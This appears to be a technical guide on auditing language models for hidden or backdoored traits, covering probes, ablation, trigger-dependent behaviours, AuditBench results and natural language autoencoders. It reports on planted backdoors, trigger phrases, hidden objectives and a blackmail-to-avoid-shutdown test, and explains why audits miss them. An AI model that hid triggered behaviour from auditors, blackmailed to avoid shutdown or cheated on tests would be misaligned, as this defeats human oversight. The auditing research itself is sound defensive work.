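If adding the owl direction makes the original model favour owls, the direction is sufficient to produce the preference under those conditions. But the original model may respond this way regardless of any later training, so steering it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the direction. To test whether it does, the auditor removes the direction from the fine-tuned model. If the preference disappears while other behaviour stays the same, the preference depended on something the removal disturbed.

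Removing the whole component can change the activation too much. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average activation was (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it. Ablation along (1, 0) turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), which is further from the flattery average than the frank average is, and may be unlike any activation the model normally produces. Blank and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the component to its value in the original model.

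Steering and ablation both need a random direction for comparison, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. For steering, the random direction should be added at the same strength as the probe's direction. For ablation, activations may hardly vary along a random direction, so removing it may change almost nothing. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore also used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction.

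The change in behaviour should also be in the direction the trait predicts. Tiwari and colleagues took a model instructed to deceive and removed 16 features that mattered both to their truthfulness probe and to the model's answer. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model still gave valid answers, so the ablation hadn't simply broken it, but its accuracy didn't improve. Removing the features changed which answers the model gave without making it honest.

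An exploratory experiment from 2026 shows why the choice of measure matters too. A researcher computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between a model trained to give bad medical advice and the original model. Adding this direction to the original model at layer 15, scaled to half the length of its activations, reduced the logit margin in favour of safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 to −0.2. A random direction of the same size reduced it only to 19.9. Based on the margin alone, the direction appeared to have installed the behaviour. The researcher then had the models write answers to 15 medical questions, and a language model rated the answers without being shown which condition each came from.

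| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Nine of the 15 answers were still safe, and the trait direction produced one more unsafe answer than the random direction. With so few questions, the gap could easily be due to chance. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model had a clearer effect, but a third of its answers were still unsafe. A margin between ready-made options can be a poor guide to the answers a model writes itself, so an auditor should measure the behaviour in the form users would see.

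### Directions that can be read but don't steer

Jia and Mu's study is a clearer example of a readable direction that had no effect. Linear probes could predict whether Gemma would follow an inserted error, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. The logit lens showed almost no difference between the cases where Gemma followed the error and those where it didn't. To test whether the probe's direction affected behaviour, Jia and Mu added it at layer 21 while the model wrote, at 11 strengths from −10 to 10.

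The test used 66 continuations in which the model had ignored the error and 66 in which it had followed it. Steering never produced a wrong answer in the first group. The error rate in the second group was 94% without steering and between 88% and 97% with it. At a steering strength of 10, the rate was 90.9% with the probe's direction and 89.4% with a random one. An early summary pooled continuations whose error rates already differed, which made steering appear to raise errors from 5.3% to 30.3%.

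This null result is not conclusive. Activation lengths vary so much between models that a push of length 10 can be large in one and negligible in another. Jia and Mu also found the model somewhat easier to control when they steered with eight directions together. At one of the strongest settings, 14 of 57 error-following examples (24.6%) changed type, compared with at most 5% for any single direction. The signal may therefore be spread over several directions, although most examples still didn't change.

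The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where an intervention has the largest effect. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small transformer with 12 layers, to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction had the largest effect at layer 7, where it lowered the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for a random direction.

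The researcher who ran the medical experiment reports a gap of about six layers between where probes best detect personality traits in a chat model and the layers that most affect those traits. Probes detected sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking best at layers 20 and 21, while the attention blocks that mattered most for sycophancy were at layers 12 to 16. The gap is approximate because the most important single component was the feed-forward block at layer 18. The evidence for the gap comes only from sycophancy, because damaging individual layers never reduced agreeableness or risk-seeking more than it reduced performance on unrelated science questions.

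### Why a failed intervention doesn't show that a trait is unused

Sometimes the probe is at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that affects the model's answers. For pairs of people, they took the model's activation for one person and replaced its component along a direction with the other person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade of birth it predicts for the first person should move towards the second person's.

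An ordinary linear regression fitted the birth years better than a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Their mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.25. But when the swap used the ordinary regression's direction, the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the ridge direction, it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to make the swap work.

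The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that a regression gives to each principal direction of the activations, which are directions chosen so that activations vary independently along them:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the trait}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1 with the trait. Another has a variance of only 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001, about what chance would produce with 100 examples. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that contains noise. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001.

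A larger penalty also turns the probe towards the difference of means, which may partly explain why that direction often steers better than a trained probe. But Emneby and colleagues found that too large a penalty made the interventions worse again. They recommend choosing the penalty by how well the direction changes the output. An auditor who does this needs fresh examples for the final test.

Ablation can also fail because the model may store the same information twice. In Jiang's simplest example, the activation is $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe stops working, but a new probe or the model itself can still read $y$ from the second entry. If the model uses the second entry, its behaviour won't change, although it still depends on $y$. If it uses the first, its behaviour will change even though $y$ is still available.

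Jiang found the same problem in small models trained on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe was almost as accurate as before in nearly every case. On parity, the removal reduced the models' own accuracy by less than 5%. Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until probes did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In transformers, this eliminated about 95% of the models' above-chance accuracy on parity, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated about 0.1%. The information had looked unimportant when only one direction was removed, but it was essential to the task or at least closely linked to something that was.

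An auditor can therefore train a new probe after each ablation before drawing conclusions. If the new probe still detects owls, unchanged behaviour isn't evidence that the model doesn't use that information. The strongest negative result in Jiang's study came from one copy of Mamba, which isn't a transformer. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new linear probe could no longer detect parity, yet the model still solved the task. That copy didn't need parity in linear form at that layer, but it could have been using a nonlinear form that the probes couldn't detect.

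## Judging a claim that a trait is absent

Suppose an auditor uses the logit lens and a direction probe to check a fine-tuned model for an owl preference, and its scores look like those of clean models. A model that does favour owls could produce the same scores if the auditor used the wrong prompts or looked at the wrong layer. The auditor therefore needs more evidence to claim that the model lacks the preference than to claim that the tests didn't detect it.

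A null result is evidence that a trait is absent only if the test prompts would activate the trait in a model that had it, and the method can detect that kind of trait. The auditor must also have chosen a suitable layer and position, and used enough prompts to distinguish a small effect from noise.

### Checking the four conditions

An auditor can't easily check directly whether an unknown trait, such as a preference for owls, was active on the test prompts. If the suspect model had visibly favoured owls, its answers would already have revealed the trait. The auditor can instead train a copy of the original model to favour owls and see whether it picks them on the same prompts. If it doesn't, the prompts are unsuitable, and the null result for the suspect model is only weak evidence that the trait is absent.

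Even on good prompts, a method can't detect every trait. The logit lens misses a preference whose direction isn't aligned with output words, and it does poorly on traits such as flattery that no single token names. A direction probe tests only the direction the auditor supplies, so finding no preference for owls doesn't show whether the model has learned pirate speech.

The result also depends on the layer, since a word may not appear in the lens until the last quarter of the layers, as in Rana's study. Reading every layer takes little work, but it makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. The auditor should therefore search the same layers in the clean models before deciding what counts as a high score.

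A confidence interval is more useful than a statement that nothing changed, because it shows how large a change the sample can rule out. Suppose the margin of "owl" over the control words is 0.02 higher on average in the fine-tuned model than in the original, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −0.18 to 0.22. Since $e^{0.22}$ is about 1.25, the data are compatible with a 25% increase in the odds of "owl" against the controls. With 10,000 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.04, so the largest compatible increase is only about 4%. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and 100 rewordings of one request provide much less information than 100 different requests.

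### Traits that need a trigger

Both methods can miss a conditional trait. If a model favours owls only when the user writes in French, the preference is stored in its weights but may not appear in its activations on an English prompt. In that case, a better lens or a cleaner direction wouldn't help.

If a share $q$ of prompts contains the trigger, the probability that $n$ random prompts all lack it is $(1-q)^n$. When 1% of prompts are in French, a set of 50 will contain no French about 60% of the time, and the auditor needs about 300 prompts to reduce this to 5%. But a few French prompts barely change the average score of 300, so the auditor should also look at the highest-scoring prompts.

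For example, one model in *AuditBench* was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automated investigator rarely identified this behaviour through ordinary chat, and that none of the tools that work on the model's activations helped. The tools that read activations, including the logit lens, used 50 generic prompts, which presumably didn't come from Anthropic researchers.

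Making the model write the user's side of the conversation did help. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it produced messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The investigator then tested how the model treated such users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

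Some triggers are narrower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to misbehave only under particular conditions. One version produced sexist content if the user's message was openly racist, but a mild or passing remark usually wasn't enough. Another needed two conditions at once, including that the user claimed to hold a federal position. If two independent conditions each occur in 5% of prompts, both occur together in only 0.25%, and the auditor needs about 1,200 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt.

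The researchers' detection method compares activations between models without generating any text, so searching many prompts takes less compute. The highest-scoring groups of prompts matched the planted conditions, including both parts of the two-part trigger. But a search like this can find a trigger only if some of the prompts contain it.

Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only with contextual cues the model picked up from its training data. An auditor who retests a repaired model on the usual questions may find nothing even though the model still misbehaves in contexts that resemble its training data. If the auditor has that data, prompts with the same format and subject belong in the test set.

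Probes may miss a trait even when the prompt includes its trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French. With the phrase in the prompt, linear probes for language still classified the activations as English throughout the middle and later layers, even though the activations contained a signal for French that affected the output.

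*LLM Forensics* (2026) summarizes how the trigger phrase raises the logits for French. Attention heads in early layers gather information about the phrase into the last position. The signal then crosses the middle layers along directions that ordinary language probes miss, and the feed-forward block in the last layer turns it into higher logits for French. The logit lens would probably also show little French before that block. A probe trained on prompts with and without the phrase might detect the signal earlier, but the auditor would have to know the phrase to train the probe.

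Another approach is to examine the weights, which are the same whether or not the trigger is present. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only after a message that began with a secret code. They then trained a single low-rank adapter on 4,660 of these copies to make any copy name its hidden topic when asked, without the code, what it had been trained on.

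They tested this adapter on the other 100 copies. A language model rated how close each guess was to the real topic, from 1 to 5.

| Method, without the trigger | Trigger is a code | Trigger is an invisible character at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once about the training topic | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| Add the trained adapter and ask once | 4.76 | 4.58 |

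When Goel and colleagues added the code to the 20 questions, ordinary conversation did about as well as the adapter, so it had done worse earlier because the trigger was missing. The adapter also worked when the triggers were invisible characters, which had never served as triggers in its training. However, an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and the reverse was also true. A null result from such an adapter is therefore weak evidence that a different kind of trait is absent. Building an adapter also takes thousands of models with known traits.

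### Measuring sensitivity with planted traits

A method's sensitivity is the share of models with a trait in which the method detects it. An auditor can measure this by planting the trait in several copies of the original model and auditing them with the same prompts, layers and thresholds as the suspect model. Ideally, the person who scores the results doesn't know which copies have the trait. Including models without the trait in the same batch also lets the auditor measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of those models that the method flags.

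Small numbers of planted models leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a method detects the owl preference in all 20 copies. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of no misses is $(1-m)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14 ,$$

so a miss rate of up to about 14% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 detections without a miss, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. The same calculation applies to false positives, because 20 clean models without a false alarm still allow a rate of 14%.

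Estimates of sensitivity are less certain when the method misses some cases. In the first Taboo study by Cywiński and colleagues, the logit lens had a 35% success rate across only 20 models, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 15% to 59%.

These intervals account only for sampling error. They apply to the suspect model only if its trait, if it has one, is like the planted traits. An auditor who tests a method on twenty planted animal preferences learns little about how well it detects flattery. A method that detects a preference for owls in a model that chooses them 60% of the time may also miss it in one that chooses them 10% of the time. An auditor can plant the trait at several strengths and report the weakest that the method detects reliably.

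The way a model is trained can make a planted trait unrealistically easy to find, as with the narrow datasets that Minder and colleagues studied. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models, where narrow training may make the planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also have unintended side effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first set of models, they found that in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts the model had gone on to invent a reply from the user. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. This happened because a bug had replaced the model's responses with user messages in about 11% of that training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. If they had missed the bug,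 a method might have appeared to detect planted behaviours when it was only detecting the bug's effects.

### How much a null result should change the estimate

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model favours owls, and uses a method with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the preference, and the method would miss 60 of them. It would correctly give a null result for 760 of the other 800. Of the 820 models with a null result, 60 (7.3%) would have the preference.

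In general, if $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-positive rate, a null result multiplies the odds that the model has the trait by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f} .$$

Here the odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the null result multiplies them by 0.3/0.95. If $s$ equals $f$, the factor is 1 and the null result provides no evidence.

| Evidence | Probability that the model favours owls |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
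| One null result, sensitivity 70% | 7.3% |
| Two null results from independent methods, each with sensitivity 70% | 2.4% |
| Two null results from methods that always agree | 7.3% |
| One null result, sensitivity 10% | 19% |

A second, independent method would miss only 18 of the 60 models with the preference that the first method missed, which lowers the probability to 2.4%. But if the second method always gives the same result as the first, it misses all 60 and the probability stays at 7.3%. A null result like the one in the last row barely changes the estimate. That row could describe a lens applied to a trait that no single token names, or to English prompts when the trigger is French.

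The logit lens and a direction probe usually fall between the two cases with two null results. They use different directions, but often on the same activations from the same prompts. Suppose that two thirds of the models with an owl preference always have it active, and each method detects 95% of these. The other third need a trigger, and each method detects only 20% of them. The average sensitivity is still 70%. If the methods' errors are independent within each group, both methods miss 43 of the 200 models with the preference, not 18, and a model with two null results still has a 5.6% probability of having the preference. Nearly all of the 43 need a trigger, so the auditor would learn more from new prompts than from using a third method on the old ones.

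The starting probability of 20% is a judgement, and people who start with different probabilities will reach different conclusions from the same test. If the auditor reports the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate, readers can redo the calculation with their own starting probability.

### Success rates on models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* gives a rough idea of how sensitive current methods are. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ordinary chat access to each model, usually with one additional tool. The investigator ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for each model and tool.

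| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
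| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all change the model's input and output text. For each, a second language model generated 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. The best tools that use activations were steering towards confession and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Each of these two beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

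The logit lens's poor result in Sheshadri and colleagues' study may partly reflect how they used it. They read it at layer 50 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, about 62% of the way through. In the studies by Rana and by Cywiński and colleagues, the words that mattered showed up after about three quarters of the layers. Sheshadri and colleagues also kept only positions where the lens's predictions differed greatly from the model's final ones, which may have removed positions where a trait word ranked highly in both. Their prompts were generic, although several of the behaviours depend on context. The result is therefore good evidence against this use of the lens, but weaker evidence against using it at late layers with a fixed word list and prompts chosen for a specific suspicion.

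*AuditBench* uses directions to steer the model, and none of its tools measures how far activations point along a direction for the planted behaviour. It therefore doesn't measure the sensitivity of direction probes. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

Average success rates also hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With the summaries from Petri, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41, so the two approaches don't always miss the same cases. A null result from ordinary chat would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the first behaviour but weak evidence against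 the second.

The training recipe made a similar difference. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents about their behaviour and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor rarely knows which of these a suspect model resembles more.

Sometimes the investigator didn't recognize the evidence in the tool's output. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An audit's sensitivity therefore depends on whoever interprets the output as well as on the tool, and an auditor should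 measure it with the same people or agents who will examine the suspect model.

The benchmark doesn't measure a false-positive rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator always has to guess. To use these success rates in the calculation above, an auditor would have to run the same investigator on models with no planted behaviour and let it report that it found nothing.

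### Natural language autoencoders

A further way to examine activations is to have a language model describe them in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two models. A verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation more accurately. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

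$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2} ,$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This helps an auditor because a sentence can express a trait that no single token names, and because the auditor doesn't need to suspect the trait in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the model described earlier, had a planted aim of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. To win, an auditing agent had to discover both the odd behaviour and the model's knowledge of these biases.

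Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with an autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but with a sensitivity of 15%, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a trait is absent. Given the earlier starting probability of 20% and false-positive rate of 5%, a null result would lower the estimated probability of the trait only to about 18%. The test also covered only one model, and the autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

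Two other results show how this method can miss a trait that is present. Autoencoders trained on a layer just below the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models and their biases. Those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through never did, although they often mentioned individual biases. An auditor who trained autoencoders only on the later layer would have missed the underlying aim.

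The other result comes from a test in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and checked whether any description of the activations at those tokens mentioned an evaluation. This happened less often than the model openly wrote that it might be in a test. The sample missed suspicions that anyone reading the response could have seen, because few of the tokens in a long response expressed them and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention them. Describing every token would help, but this is impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens because each description is hundreds of tokens long.

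An autoencoder can leave a trait out of a description with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance. If an owl preference accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the FVE by at most about 0.01, so training does little to make the description include it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

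The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, claims about a person or thing in it 28%, and claims about a detail 24%. Claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true.

The same post tests whether accurate reconstruction guarantees accurate descriptions. The verbalizer and reconstructor are first trained on summaries by Claude, then with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The final FVE was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second, but 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. Even for the first, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end, down from 21% before reinforcement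 learning. One explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on what the description says about the last token, which tended to be right in both. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and the training set was a fifth of the size that Anthropic used, so larger autoencoders may do better.

Some evidence suggests that the descriptions contain real information despite these errors. Anthropic found signs in them that Claude was aware of being evaluated for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. As with the lens, a comparison between conditions is more reliable than a single description. If "owl" appears much more often in descriptions of the fine-tuned model than in those of the original, the auditor has a lead to test by other means. If it appears in neither, the auditor needs to measure how often the method detects the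 trait when it is present, as with any other null result.

### Wording a null result

A report of a null result should name the trait, the model, the prompts, the layers and positions, the methods and their measured sensitivity. For an owl preference, with invented numbers, it could read:

> The auditors did not detect a preference for owls in model M, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 2,000 English requests for a story, a name or a logo, and examined the position just before the model would name an animal. They applied the logit lens at layers 20 to 27 and a difference-of-means direction from the original model at layers 8 to 20. At thresholds that flagged 1 of 20 clean models, the two methods together flagged 17 of 20 models with a planted owl preference that was always active, and 2 of 20 models with one that appeared only in French.

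A claim that a trait is absent should also include the result and sensitivity of any behavioural test the auditors ran, because the best behavioural tools in *AuditBench* found more than the tools that use activations.

After this null result, a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the model has an always-active preference should lower it to about 4%, while one who saw the same chance of a preference that appears only in French should lower it only to about 19%. Both readers would get the same assurance from the statement "Model M has no preference for owls", although the audit could hardly have detected the French version.
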